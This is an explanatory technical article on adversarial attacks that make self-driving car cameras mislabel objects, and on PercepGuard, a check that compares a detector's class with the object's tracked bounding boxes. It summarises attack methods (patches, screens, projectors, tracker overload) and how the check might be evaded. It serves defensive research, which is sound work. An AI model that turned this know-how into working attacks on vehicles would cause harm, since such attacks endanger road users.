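# Detecting attacks that make a self-driving car's cameras misread object classes

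## How a car's camera names objects, and how attackers change the name

A self-driving car with cameras runs software that finds the objects in each image, gives each one a class such as car, person or stop sign, and tracks it from image to image. The car's driving decisions depend on those classes. A misclassification attack makes the software give an existing object the wrong class, usually one the attacker has chosen. Researchers have used stickers, screens and projected light to do this on test systems.

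Some defences search the image for signs of tampering. Others compare the class with something else the car has measured about the object, such as the way its outline moves across the image. A defence of this second kind is a consistency check, which raises an alarm when the class and the other evidence disagree. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) proposed PercepGuard, a consistency check that later researchers have tested, extended and partly undercut.

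An attacker could fix a screen to the back of a truck and display a pattern that makes a following self-driving car's software label the truck a person. On a highway, the car would brake hard without the drivers behind it expecting it. Whether a defence could catch the wrong label in time depends on what the software produces at each step between the camera and the brakes.

### From camera frame to driving decision

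The camera delivers a stream of still images, or frames. Each frame goes to an object detector, a neural network that finds objects and outputs a bounding box, a class and a confidence for each one. The bounding box is the rectangle around the object, which Man and colleagues write as (x, y, h, w), for the position of the centre, the height and the width. Some detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. Others, such as YOLOv3, do both in a single pass.

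A list of boxes for one frame does not tell the car which box in the next frame belongs to the same truck. A second program, the tracker, makes that link. A common method is to extrapolate each known object's recent motion, which gives a predicted box for the new frame, and to match the prediction with the detected box that overlaps it best. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

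IoU = (area that both boxes share) / (area that the two boxes cover together)

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Suppose two boxes each measure 100 by 100 pixels and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is about 0.67. A tracker would normally treat the boxes as the same object. The formula does not use the object's class.

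A track is the sequence of boxes that the tracker assigns to one object. A prediction module uses the track to estimate where the object will go next, the planner chooses a manoeuvre, and the controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, describe a closed loop of perception, planning and control, in which a perception error can affect how the car moves. In their example, an attack on LiDAR, the laser scanner that many self-driving cars carry, creates false laser points that make the software report an obstacle that is not there. The car brakes hard on a highway, and the cars behind run into it.

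The truck goes through the same steps. It holds a steady distance, so its box stays near the middle of the image and barely changes size. Successive boxes overlap almost completely, so the tracker keeps them in one track. Then the screen lights up and the detector's class changes from truck to person. If the box stays as it was, the planner receives an object labelled "person" with the track of a truck. Man and colleagues built their defence on this mismatch. They observe that detection and tracking systems traditionally predict the class and the track independently, so corrupting one does not necessarily corrupt the other.

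In real driving software, an object's class affects how the software tracks it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and examined two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware. Both systems use different tracker settings for different types of object. They also penalise a match between a new detection and an existing track when the types differ, so a wrong class can break the track.

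Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on recorded driving data with a research tracker. When they changed a nearby vehicle's label from car to motorcycle, the tracker opened a second track for the supposed motorcycle. After half a second of the wrong label, it deleted the original track and the car's history. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the software had no predicted path for a real car close by. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and add that the result depends on how the tracker and predictor are built. It still matters for consistency checks, because a check that relies on the track would have less than half a second of boxes just after the label changed.

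### Vanished, invented and hijacked objects

Attackers can corrupt the detector's output in other ways, and a defence against one kind of corruption may be useless against another.

In a disappearance attack, the detector outputs no box for a real object. *AdROD* (2026), a study of a hardened detector, includes an outdoor test of such a patch, in which an unmodified YOLO detector began to miss a stop sign at frame 126 of the recording. A check that compares an object's class with its track cannot work here because the missed object has neither.

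A creation attack makes a detector produce a box where there is no object. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) demonstrated this with posters on the road surface, printed with patterns that made camera-based 3D detectors report nonexistent obstacles.

Tracker hijacking targets the boxes around detected objects. Jia and colleagues showed in 2020 that shifting an object's box for only a few frames can put the tracker on a wrong path, which it then keeps following. The object's class may stay correct throughout. This is a problem for a consistency check because the check relies on the track being correct.

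The difference between creation and misclassification can be small, as a road test by Man and colleagues shows. They mounted a monitor on the back of a pickup truck and filmed it from a following car. When the monitor showed an ordinary picture of a person, the detector reported both a truck and a person, which is a creation attack. When the monitor showed a computed pattern, the detector labelled the truck itself a person. Only the second result is misclassification in the strict sense, as in the case of the truck on the highway.

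Researchers have studied this case less than one might expect. The table of attacks that Zhang and colleagues compiled lists one paper on misclassification by camera patch and five on traffic signs that the software misreads or misses. It gives braking as the consequence of invented objects and collision as the consequence of removed ones, but for misclassified objects it lists only "unexpected driving decisions". It is plausible that a car would stop for a truck labelled as a person, given how planners respond to pedestrians, but researchers have tested this much less than the corresponding claim about phantom obstacles.

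### Where an attacker can act

Man and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker interferes: the physical object, the sensor, or the data after the sensor captures it.

Attacks on the object are the best known. Most use an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a neural network err. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier misclassified it as a different sign. A screen, unlike a printed sticker, can change its pattern as the scene changes. A projector leaves no trace once it is switched off, and attackers in a 2021 study switched theirs on in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors. But when Man and colleagues projected a stop sign onto a truck, the truck's paint obscured the image and the detector detected no sign.

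An attacker who cannot touch the object can interfere with the camera instead. Light shone into the lens creates ghost images. Sound at the right frequency blurs the picture by disturbing the mechanism that steadies the camera. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the sensor's electronics. The truck in the example would show no visible sign of any of these attacks. These methods are hard to use on a moving car. Zhang and colleagues note that acoustic and electromagnetic attacks need close range and precise alignment, and that lasers and strong lights are difficult to keep on target.

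The third place an attacker can act is inside the car, between the camera and the software that reads its images, where they can change any pixel. Man and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model because someone with that access could just as easily change the car's decisions, which makes it a problem for intrusion detection. Other researchers treat injected images as a threat in their own right and have built separate defences against them.

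### What the attacker knows, and how large a change to expect

Most of these studies assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's internals, including its architecture and learned parameters. The attacker can then calculate how changing each pixel would shift the output, and adjust a pattern step by step to move the output towards the chosen class. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals and has to work from the system's outputs or from a substitute network. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception, of which 20 are white-box.

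Man and colleagues assume an even stronger attacker, who knows the network's parameters and has the raw video frames from the victim's camera. In the harder version of their test, he also knows the defence's parameters, which makes him an adaptive attacker. They assume only that he has not tampered with the car's own hardware and software.

This assumption favours the attacker, which is appropriate for testing a defence, because a check that withstands someone who knows everything should also withstand someone who knows less. But it is misleading as a guide to how much danger cars are in today. Zhang and colleagues report that black-box versions of attacks are usually weaker, and they doubt that some of the knowledge published attacks require is available to anyone outside the car.

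The size of the change is a separate matter, and here a good deal of earlier work on defences does not carry over. The classic adversarial example is a digital image with a faint disturbance added to it. If δ stands for the change to the pixels, the standard assumption is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε, for example 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The reason for the limit was that a person looking at the image should not notice anything. Many defences are trained, or come with a mathematical guarantee, for changes within it.

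The screen on the truck far exceeds that limit. It covers only part of the image, but it can turn black pixels there white. A guarantee that holds for changes of up to 8 steps does not cover a change of 200. The screen has to make large changes because a faint pattern would be lost to distance, glare and the camera's own noise. The attacker also need not be subtle, since, as Man and colleagues point out, no human examines the frames before they reach the planner.

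AdvIT, a 2019 defence for video, looks for disturbances that break the optical flow, the pattern of apparent motion from one frame to the next. Faint noise computed separately for each frame breaks the flow, but a patch can keep it consistent over many frames, so AdvIT can miss the patch.

Other defences don't assume the change is small, but each is designed for a single attack method, usually patches, so a new method needs a new defence. This is the main argument for checking the detector's output. The planner receives a class and a track whether the attacker used a sticker, a projector or a loudspeaker, and the check compares the two.

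### What works on cars that people can buy

Nearly all demonstrations so far have used research software. The most direct evidence on commercial vehicles comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It tested attacks from academic papers against commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions of those systems, but that success did not generalise, and overall the attacks worked much less often than expected.

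Part of the explanation is a design feature that the study calls spatial memorization. Once the system detects a sign, it retains that detection until the car has passed the sign. An attacker who wants to keep the sign hidden must therefore prevent detection in every frame of the approach.

It is unclear how much this should reassure anyone about the truck. The study covers the recognition of traffic signs, not the classes a car gives to other vehicles, and remembering a fixed position helps little with an object that moves. A commercial tracker might similarly keep a vehicle's earlier class, but that would need its own test. The safer conclusion is that an attack's success against an isolated detector is weak evidence that it would succeed against a finished product.

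Zhang and colleagues reach the same view in their review of the literature. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR or radar, so if a camera labels a truck "person", a laser scan may show that the object is too large. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localization in their review had been tested against such a combination. Some cars lack this protection. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, cite Tesla's driver-assistance systems as the leading example of a design that deliberately omits LiDAR and radar.

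Attackers also have to make the error last. Tracking software smooths over brief errors, so a wrong class in one frame will probably change nothing. *AdROD* cites earlier system-level work on stop signs suggesting that a car breaks a traffic rule only after detection has failed over several frames. Zhang and colleagues add that a patch is hardest to keep effective when the victim and the target are both moving and far apart, because the camera's view changes while the printed pattern does not. The truck may be a relatively easy case in this respect, because two vehicles at the same speed keep nearly the same distance and angle, and a screen can adjust its pattern.

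Distance severely limits attacks from a fixed spot. The road posters in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* worked best at 9 to 10 metres, and farther away the pattern took up too little of the image. A car at 30 metres per second covers 10 metres in a third of a second. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reported strong results for a pedestrian with a patch on ordinary A4 paper, filmed from a car as it approached from 20 metres away. Both studies tested their attacks on research detectors.

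The evidence therefore supports some parts of the highway scenario better than others. On a public road, Man and colleagues got a detector to label a moving truck as a person. But human drivers controlled both vehicles, on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, and the detector processed the video afterwards, so no car braked in response. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here made a commercial car misclassify a vehicle or stop on a highway.

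Checks that compare an object's class with its track could also lose their inputs as commercial designs move towards end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a network need not output a class or a track at any point, and these checks can only run where the software still produces both. In 2022 Xu and colleagues set end-to-end systems aside as academic work that was not ready for commercial use, but Lopez Pellicer and colleagues now describe an industry trend towards them.

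## Whether bounding boxes tell object classes apart

Where the software produces both a class and a track, the check still needs a way to infer the class from the track. A track contains only the box's x, y, height and width in each frame. The first problem Man and colleagues listed when they described their design was whether these four numbers hold enough information to distinguish classes. Part of the answer can be worked out from camera geometry, and the rest has to come from recorded traffic.

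### What one box shows

The pinhole model of a camera assumes that light reaches the image in straight lines through a single point. Under that assumption,

image height = focal length × real height / distance

with the focal length in pixels. The same formula holds for width. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and two objects 20 metres ahead. A person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide gives a box about 85 pixels high and 25 wide. The rear of a car, 1.5 metres high and 1.8 metres wide, gives a box about 75 pixels high and 90 wide.

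Height alone settles very little. The same car at 17.6 metres would also be 85 pixels high, and a single camera does not measure distance. Shape is a better clue, because distance and focal length affect height and width equally and so drop out of the ratio:

box width / box height = real width / real height

The person's width-to-height ratio is about 0.3 and the car's is 1.2, at any distance. These ratios are far enough apart to distinguish the two even with some error in the box. At 60 metres the person's box is only 8 pixels wide and 28 high, but even if the detector draws it 2 pixels too wide, the ratio stays below 0.4.

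The ratio of a bounding box's width to its height changes with the angle of view. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high has a ratio of 3 from the side. A cyclist is about as narrow as a pedestrian from behind, but roughly as wide as tall from the side, which is close to the shape of a car's rear.

On a flat road, the vertical position of the box adds some information. If the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, the pinhole formula puts a point on the road 20 metres ahead at 70 pixels below the horizon. The person's feet and the car's tyres both touch the road there, so the bottom of each box is 70 pixels below the horizon. Dividing a box's height by those 70 pixels cancels the distance, and multiplying by 1.4 metres gives the real height, which is 1.7 metres for the person and 1.5 for the car. Those heights are too close to help much in telling the two apart, but a truck 3 metres tall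 would stand out. So would a road sign, because its box usually lies entirely above the horizon. The estimate will be wrong if a hill, or the self-driving car's nose dipping as it brakes, moves the horizon in the image.

### What changes from frame to frame

A sequence of boxes also shows how an object moves relative to the camera. Suppose the ego vehicle, the car carrying the camera, drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and each object in the table starts 20 metres in front of it. The table lists each box as height × width in pixels.

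| Object | Box at the start | Box one second later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing person | 85 × 25 | 170 × 50 | 2.0 times |
| Parked car | 75 × 90 | 150 × 180 | 2.0 times |
| Person walking away at 1.5 m/s | 85 × 25 | 148 × 43 | 1.7 times |
| Car ahead, driving at 10 m/s | 75 × 90 | 75 × 90 | none |

The bounding boxes of the parked car and the standing person grow by the same factor, because the growth factor is the old distance divided by the new one and doesn't depend on the object's real size. Growth therefore distinguishes objects moving at traffic speed from those standing still or walking, but it can't distinguish a parked car from a person at the roadside. For those, the check has to rely on shape.

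A box's growth also depends only on relative speed. If the ego vehicle were waiting at a crossing, a pedestrian would produce a box as constant as the highway truck's. A detector could not distinguish these situations using only the box's four numbers, but it could if it also had the ego vehicle's speed.

The box's sideways movement follows the same geometry. A person on the sidewalk, 4 metres to the right of the camera's path, appears 100 pixels right of the centre at a distance of 40 metres, 200 pixels at 20 metres and 400 pixels at 10 metres, so the box moves outwards faster as the camera approaches. The box around a car parked at the kerb moves in nearly the same way.

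Pedestrians and cars are easier to tell apart by their boxes' motion when they are crossing the road. At 20 metres, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second moves about 75 pixels per second across the image, while a car crossing at 10 metres per second moves about 500. But this comparison assumes that the camera is not turning. Man and colleagues describe a vehicle turning at an intersection, whose camera sweeps past a person on the sidewalk. The person's box moves across the image much as a crossing car's box would if the vehicle with the camera were waiting at a red light.

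### What recorded traffic shows

Man and colleagues tested these intuitions on dashcam recordings from BDD100K (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 100,000 videos that drivers in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States had uploaded. For 2,000 of the videos, each about 40 seconds long, annotators drew boxes around the objects five times per second and linked the boxes of each object into a track. The training and validation videos contain about 131,000 tracks and 3.3 million boxes, an average of 25 boxes or five seconds per track.

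Object classes are harder to tell apart in these images than in the worked example. The annotators marked about two thirds of the boxes as occluded, meaning the object was partly hidden, and about a tenth as cut off by the edge of the image. If a detector outlines only the visible half of the car in the example, its box's ratio of width to height falls from 1.2 to 0.6, two thirds of the way to a person's.

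The classes are also very uneven. Yu and colleagues count 97,000 tracks of cars and 24,000 of people, but only 4,600 of trucks, 1,800 of bicycles and 1,500 of buses. A program that always answered "car" would be right about three times in four. Man and colleagues selected these five classes but used only about 5,000 tracks in total because of the imbalance. They do not report how many tracks came from each class. If there were 1,000 from each, guessing would be right one time in five. The tracking data has no class for traffic signs, so none of the results on it concern signs.

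Before training anything, Man and colleagues plotted the centres of the boxes in the image. Cars cluster in the middle. People appear on both sides of the road, but more often on the right, because Americans drive on the right and the right-hand sidewalk is closer to the camera.

In a second pair of plots, Man and colleagues show where cars and people that started near the centre of the image were five frames later (one second in this dataset). Most of the cars were still near the centre, as one would expect of vehicles driving ahead. People on the sidewalk tended to drift right, and people crossing the street appeared on both sides of the centre.

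The plots agree with the geometry, but they are weak evidence that a bounding-box check would work. They cover two of the five classes and show how each behaves on average, but they don't show how much the two overlap. A car parked at the right-hand kerb would appear among the pedestrians in both pairs of plots.

Better evidence comes from the track classifier, a neural network that predicts an object's class from its sequence of boxes. Man and colleagues trained it on the annotators' boxes but tested it on boxes predicted by the detector YOLOv3, since a car on the road has no annotator. It gave the correct class for 95% of the test tracks, even though YOLOv3's boxes were far from perfect. They scored 55.3 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure that falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or places boxes badly. The differences between classes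 were therefore large enough for the classifier to recognize despite ordinary detector errors.

Man and colleagues assembled the tracks by matching YOLOv3's boxes to the annotators' boxes, which made the test easier than driving. A tracker on the road has no annotations to match against and will sometimes join boxes from two different objects. The paper also reports the 95% only as an average over five classes. A check could tolerate the errors if most are trucks classified as cars, but not if most are people classified as cars, because telling people from cars is the distinction that matters most.

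### A second test with worse results for pedestrians

In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the published PercepGuard code as a comparison for their own defence, which also estimates an object's size in three dimensions. They used the same five classes, with recordings from two other driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and from a simulator.

The box-based classifier recovered the true class of every attacked vehicle, but it often classified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. It gave the true class for 72.7% of all attacked objects. It also disagreed with 23.3% of the detector's correct labels, compared with the 5% implied by the original test.

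The *PhySense* researchers offer two explanations: their attacks had changed the boxes as well as the labels, and training on those altered boxes pushed the network towards answering "vehicle". If they are right, part of the gap comes from the training data used in this comparison, since Man and colleagues had trained on the annotators' clean boxes. The 23.3% would then be an unfair measure of how much boxes can reveal.

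The other explanation does concern the boxes. The attacks worked in some frames and failed in others, which left gaps in the tracks. Objects then appeared to jump, and the network classified some cyclists as vehicles because it treated the jumps as speed. The four numbers don't include the time of measurement, so a slow object with missing frames can produce a similar sequence to a fast object with none. A check used on the road would have to handle gaps whether or not an attacker caused them.

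### How far the boxes must move to change the class

High accuracy on ordinary tracks does not guarantee that the classifier is stable. Neural networks often change their answer after a tiny change to the input, and a track classifier with that weakness could fail if the boxes shifted by a few pixels. Man and colleagues tested this by altering the boxes directly. For each track B they searched for an altered track B′ that minimised

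class loss(B′) + c × overlap loss(B, B′)

The class loss is the network's highest score for any other class minus its score for the target class, so it is negative when the target class scores highest. The overlap loss measures how far the altered boxes have moved from the originals, and the constant c sets the balance between the two losses. The search therefore aims to produce the wrong class while keeping as much overlap with the original boxes as possible.

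The experiment used 181 sequences of ten boxes each. In over 87% of the sequences, the altered boxes that changed the class had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the originals. In the worked example, the car's box is 90 pixels wide. Sliding it 30 pixels sideways gives an IoU of 0.5, and so does halving its width. Giving it a person's proportions at the same height would shrink it to 22 pixels wide, for an IoU of about 0.25.

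This result is somewhat reassuring because, for most tracks, the classifier appears to rely on broad differences in shape and movement that small changes to the boxes do not erase. Man and colleagues conclude that an attacker "needs to alter the bounding boxes significantly", which is a little too strong. Their search found certain large changes that work, but it cannot rule out smaller ones, because this kind of optimisation can miss the best solution. And up to 23 of the 181 sequences changed class while the boxes still overlapped by more than half.

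An IoU of 0.5 is also a fairly small margin. A detector can be almost this far off without any attack and still be counted as correct, because object detection benchmarks commonly accept a predicted box if its IoU with the annotator's box is at least 0.5. The test does not cover how an attacker would move the boxes. It directly changed the numbers that define them, whereas a patch on a truck has to change those numbers through the camera and the detector.

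### Where different classes have similar boxes

Some classes are hard to separate because the objects are alike. Trucks, buses and cars follow the same lanes at the same speeds, and a small truck may be no larger than a big car. In *PhySense*, the remaining errors were mostly between cars and trucks, even though that defence also uses texture, behaviour and interactions with other objects. A check that uses only bounding boxes is unlikely to do better.

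Slow traffic causes a different kind of confusion, because a vehicle at walking pace moves like a pedestrian. When Man and colleagues showed pictures of people on the truck's monitor in their road tests, the check missed two of the cases in which the detector reported a person. Both vehicles were moving at 2 mph. That version of the check also used the ego vehicle's speed, but 2 mph is a reasonable speed for someone on foot. Man and colleagues suggest that a human driver could step in at such speeds. A driverless car has no one to do so, though an unnecessary stop at 2 mph is unlikely to hurt anyone.

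The positions of boxes in the image depend on where the recordings were made. Man and colleagues say it would be unwise to train the classifier on American data and deploy it in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left and the nearer sidewalk is on the other side. Mirroring the training boxes would correct for this, but not for narrower streets or different vehicles. Boxes also depend on the camera, since doubling the focal length doubles each box's width and height and its distance from the centre of the image.

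They argue that additional training on local data may be enough, and point to an experiment in which the network, trained on simulated traffic, correctly passed 83% of the unattacked objects in BDD100K. This shows that some of what the network learned carried over from simulated roads to real ones, but the experiment didn't test their suggestion because it included neither additional training nor a second country.

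### Whether coarse classes are enough

Man and colleagues argue that a check meant to detect attacks does not need to separate similar classes, because for safety "only coarse-grained categorization is necessary". Cars, buses and trucks can form one group, since all of them can travel fast enough to endanger people. Pedestrians and cyclists belong to a less protected group. The check then only has to detect when a label changes from one group to the other, such as from truck to person.

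This is a reasonable answer for cars and trucks. Yu and colleagues make the same point about the confusions in *PhySense*. A self-driving car is likely to respond to a car or a truck in much the same way, so mixing them up may do little harm.

It is less convincing for other members of the group. The tracker that Zhang and colleagues tested deleted a car's track when they changed the car's label to motorcycle. If the coarse scheme counts motorcycles as vehicles, the check would miss that change. Buses are also a problem, because American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and a self-driving car that mistakes the bus for a truck may not stop.

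The argument fails outright for traffic signs. Man and colleagues also trained a classifier on simulated traffic to identify objects as vehicles, pedestrians or traffic signs. This lets the check catch a vehicle that the detector labels as a sign, because a real sign does not travel down the road ahead of the car. In the road tests, they displayed and projected pictures of stop signs on the back of a moving truck, and the check caught every one that the detector recognised.

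But stop signs and speed-limit signs are both in the sign group, so the check cannot detect an attack that makes the detector read one as the other. The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues were an attack of this kind. Yu and colleagues say that misreading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign could cause a collision at a crossroads.

Splitting the sign class in two would not solve the problem, because the boxes contain almost nothing that could distinguish the two new classes. If a stop sign and a speed-limit sign stood on identical posts at the same spot beside the road, their boxes would follow the same path across the image and grow by the same factor as the car approached. The shapes of the boxes would not reliably distinguish them either. In much of Europe speed-limit signs are round, and a circle and an octagon both fit a square box. American speed-limit signs are somewhat taller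 than they are wide, but so is the box around a stop sign turned partly away from the camera.

More frames or the ego vehicle's speed would not help, since both signs are fixed to the ground. Detecting this substitution requires evidence about the sign's colour, text or true outline, or a map that records which sign is there.

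## Classifying a track while the car is moving

While the car is moving, the tracker keeps adding boxes to each object's track, and the car must classify the object before reaching it. Man and colleagues therefore classify the object again after each new box. Processing each box and waiting to collect enough of them can both delay an alarm. The processing time is almost certainly negligible, but the wait could be either a sixth of a second or a whole second. The published results aren't enough to tell which.

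### A network that takes one box at a time

An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, which is awkward for tracks. A truck that has been ahead for a minute may have 1,800 boxes, and a cyclist who has just come round a corner may have three. A recurrent network can process both, because it takes one box at a time. After each box it stores a short list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the track so far. It then combines that list with the next box:

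g_i = R(b_i, g_(i−1))

Here b_i is the newest box, g_(i−1) is the hidden state before it arrived, and R is the network, which has the same parameters at every step.

In the simplest recurrent networks each new input largely overwrites the state, so information from early frames fades quickly. Man and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 to deal with this problem. An LSTM carries a second list, the cell state, and in its usual form it has three gates that control what happens to that list. Each gate outputs numbers between 0 and 1:

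new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × candidate values

hidden state = output gate × tanh(new cell state)

A forget gate near 1 preserves an old value and one near 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the new information to add, and the output gate sets how much of the result to pass on. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes the gates and the candidate values from the new box and the previous hidden state, using parameters that it learned in training. One number in the cell state might, for example, come to represent how fast the box has been growing. A forget gate near 1 would then carry that number through a frame in which another car half hides the object. (Real networks rarely divide the work so neatly.)

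The network in PercepGuard is very small. It is the standard LSTM from the Keras software library, with 50 units. The paper gives no parameter count, but simple arithmetic produces one. The three gates and the candidate values each need 50 outputs, and each output depends on the four box numbers, the 50 numbers of the hidden state and one constant:

4 × 50 × (4 + 50 + 1) = 11,000 parameters

A last layer that scores five classes adds 5 × (50 + 1) = 255 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the whole classifier fits in about 45 kilobytes. Processing one box takes roughly 11,000 multiplications, or an estimated 11 millionths of a second on a processor that does a billion per second. Man and colleagues report no running time, and the overhead of calling the network could easily take longer than the arithmetic.

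### From a new box to an alarm

For each tracked object, the check repeats the same steps whenever a box arrives:

1. It adds one to the object's frame count, t.
2. It feeds the box, with its numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, into the LSTM and stores the new state.
3. The last layer turns the hidden state into a score for each class, such as 78% for car and 5% for person. The class with the highest score is c′.
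4. If t has reached a set minimum and c′ differs from the detector's class c, the check raises an alarm.

The stored state summarizes all the earlier boxes, so each new box takes only one update, however long the track is. Without it, the check would have to run the whole track through the network at every frame, which would take a thousand updates at the thousandth frame. Computation and memory still grow with the number of objects, because each track needs its own update and its own 100 stored numbers (50 each for the hidden state and the cell state).

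The minimum frame count need not delay an alarm for the highway truck. Suppose the car has followed the truck for ten seconds when the screen lights up. The count has already passed the minimum, and the stored state comes from ten seconds of a truck's boxes. When the detector's class changes to person, the check can raise an alarm in that same frame. This follows from the algorithm, but it would need a separate test, because Man and colleagues designed their simulated attacks to alter every frame of a video.

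There is still a wait if the track is new, for example when a truck pulls in ahead with its screen already on. The wrong label could also make the tracker open a new track, as it did when Zhang and colleagues relabelled a car as a motorcycle, and the frame count would restart from zero. Copying the stored state from the old track to a new one in the same place might avoid the restart, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

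### How long five frames take

In the tests on BDD100K, accuracy on unattacked tracks levelled off at about four or five frames. Man and colleagues convert five frames to 0.17 seconds by assuming a camera that records 30 frames per second. But their BDD100K tracks have five frames per second, as does the simulated traffic they used to train the version for their road tests, so five frames of that data span about a second. The paper doesn't give the frame rate of the dashcam in the road tests, so none of its results are known to come from video at 30 frames per second.

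The frame rate matters because five frames contain much less movement at 30 frames per second than at five. If a vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second towards a parked car 20 metres ahead, the parked car's bounding box grows by 67% between the first and fifth frames at five frames per second, but by only 7% at 30. For a box that starts 75 pixels high, 7% is about 5 pixels, and ordinary detector error could hide much of that.

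A network trained at one frame rate could also misjudge speed at the other. For example, a car crossing 20 metres ahead at 10 metres per second moves about 17 pixels between frames at 30 frames per second. A pedestrian crossing at the same distance moves about 15 pixels between frames at five frames per second. The network receives no time stamps, so if it was trained at five frames per second, the car's movement between frames would closely resemble that of the pedestrians in its training data. The shape of the bounding box would still help the network tell them apart.

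Engineers could work around this in three ways. They could retrain the network at the camera's real frame rate, though it might then need more than five frames. They could give it only every sixth frame, which would match the training data but bring back the one-second wait. Or they could add the time since the last box as a fifth input, which would add only 200 parameters. This input might also help with the gaps in tracks that caused the classifier to make errors in the *PhySense* tests.

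The camera's frame rate is only an upper limit, because the perception software may process frames more slowly than the camera captures them. Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, timed a full pipeline of detector and tracker on five graphics processors. Without an attack, the pipeline took between 0.013 and 0.13 seconds per frame. The table gives the wait for five frames if the software finishes each frame before it starts the next.

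| What limits the frame rate | Time per frame | Five frames | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera at 30 frames per second | 0.033 s | 0.17 s | 5 m |
| RTX 2080 Ti, the processor in the test car | 0.062 s | 0.31 s | 9 m |
| Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer | 0.13 s | 0.65 s | 20 m |
| Frame rate of the BDD100K tracks | 0.2 s | 1 s | 30 m |

If the planner brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as it receives the label "person", the car will have slowed by about 1.4 metres per second when an alarm comes at 0.17 seconds. After a full second it will have slowed by 8 metres per second, or nearly 30 kilometres per hour, with traffic behind it. A one-second check would therefore be too slow to prevent the sudden braking unless the planner held back on braking while the track was new, which would be dangerous if the person were real.

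### What newer perception software has to supply

For every object in every frame, the check needs a class, a box and a link to the object's earlier boxes. Recent detectors such as YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR still supply the classes and boxes, and standard trackers can link them. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, ran all three detectors on recorded driving scenes and passed their boxes to such trackers, even though these detectors do away with non-maximum suppression, the step in which older detectors delete duplicate boxes around the same object. This doesn't show how well the track classifier would work with them, since each detector makes its own errors. There is some reason for optimism, because Man and colleagues got similar results when they replaced YOLOv3 with the older Faster R-CNN.

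Other systems output three-dimensional boxes, typically with seven numbers for position, size and heading. Man and colleagues suggest using such boxes as input but did not test them. The network would grow only slightly, from 11,000 LSTM parameters to 11,600. The evidence could be much better, because the box would give the object's size in metres regardless of its distance or the camera's focal length.

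That advantage may disappear when the three-dimensional box comes from the camera alone. Some camera-only detectors estimate an object's size as a correction to the average size of its class. If an attack makes such a detector label a truck as a person, the detector starts from a person's dimensions, and the resulting box may agree with the false label. Size measured by a laser scanner would not have this problem.

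A similar concern applies when one neural network both detects objects and tracks them, because a pattern that changes an object's class is then more likely to disturb its track, and vice versa. Man and colleagues tested only the more common arrangement, in which a separate tracker links the detector's boxes across frames.

Some end-to-end driving networks produce boxes and tracks as intermediate results. The check could use those results, but the driving commands might not depend on them. The network could then mislabel a truck without braking, or brake for the screen while its intermediate label stayed correct. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence that the attack had affected the driving.

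### Overloading the tracker

An attacker can also make the software too slow to be useful, without changing any object's class, by overloading the step that matches boxes to tracks. The tracker compares each known track with each new box, so its work grows with the number of tracks multiplied by the number of boxes. An attack that makes the detector report hundreds of false objects increases both numbers.

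*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits how trackers add and drop objects. A tracker confirms a new object only after detecting it in several consecutive frames, and it keeps a lost object's track for a while in case the object is only hidden. The attack produces false boxes in one region of the image until the tracker confirms them, then moves to another region. It returns to the first region just before those tracks expire.

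Limiting the number of boxes the detector outputs does not stop the attack, because tracks accumulate from frame to frame. If the detector can output D boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost tracks for R frames, the attacker can build up to R × D tracks. With 10 boxes and 30 frames, that is 300 tracks and 3,000 comparisons per frame, compared with 100 comparisons for ten real objects. In simulated drives with Baidu's Apollo software, the attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs according to the paper's abstract and 70% according to its introduction. Both give a crash rate of around 30% for earlier attacks, which targeted only the detector.

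SlowTrack changed digital images, but projectors can produce the same kind of overload outdoors. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds from projected patterns. Muller and colleagues projected their own patterns onto walls, signs and vehicles in 34 real-world attacks. They recorded the scenes from a test car, then replayed the recordings through the car's software while it was stationary. The delay averaged 1.79 seconds and reached 3 seconds on the car's own processor. The weakest processor, the Jetson Nano, took up to 8.1 seconds. The tracker accounted for 42% of the processing time across their experiments, almost the same share as the removal of duplicate boxes.

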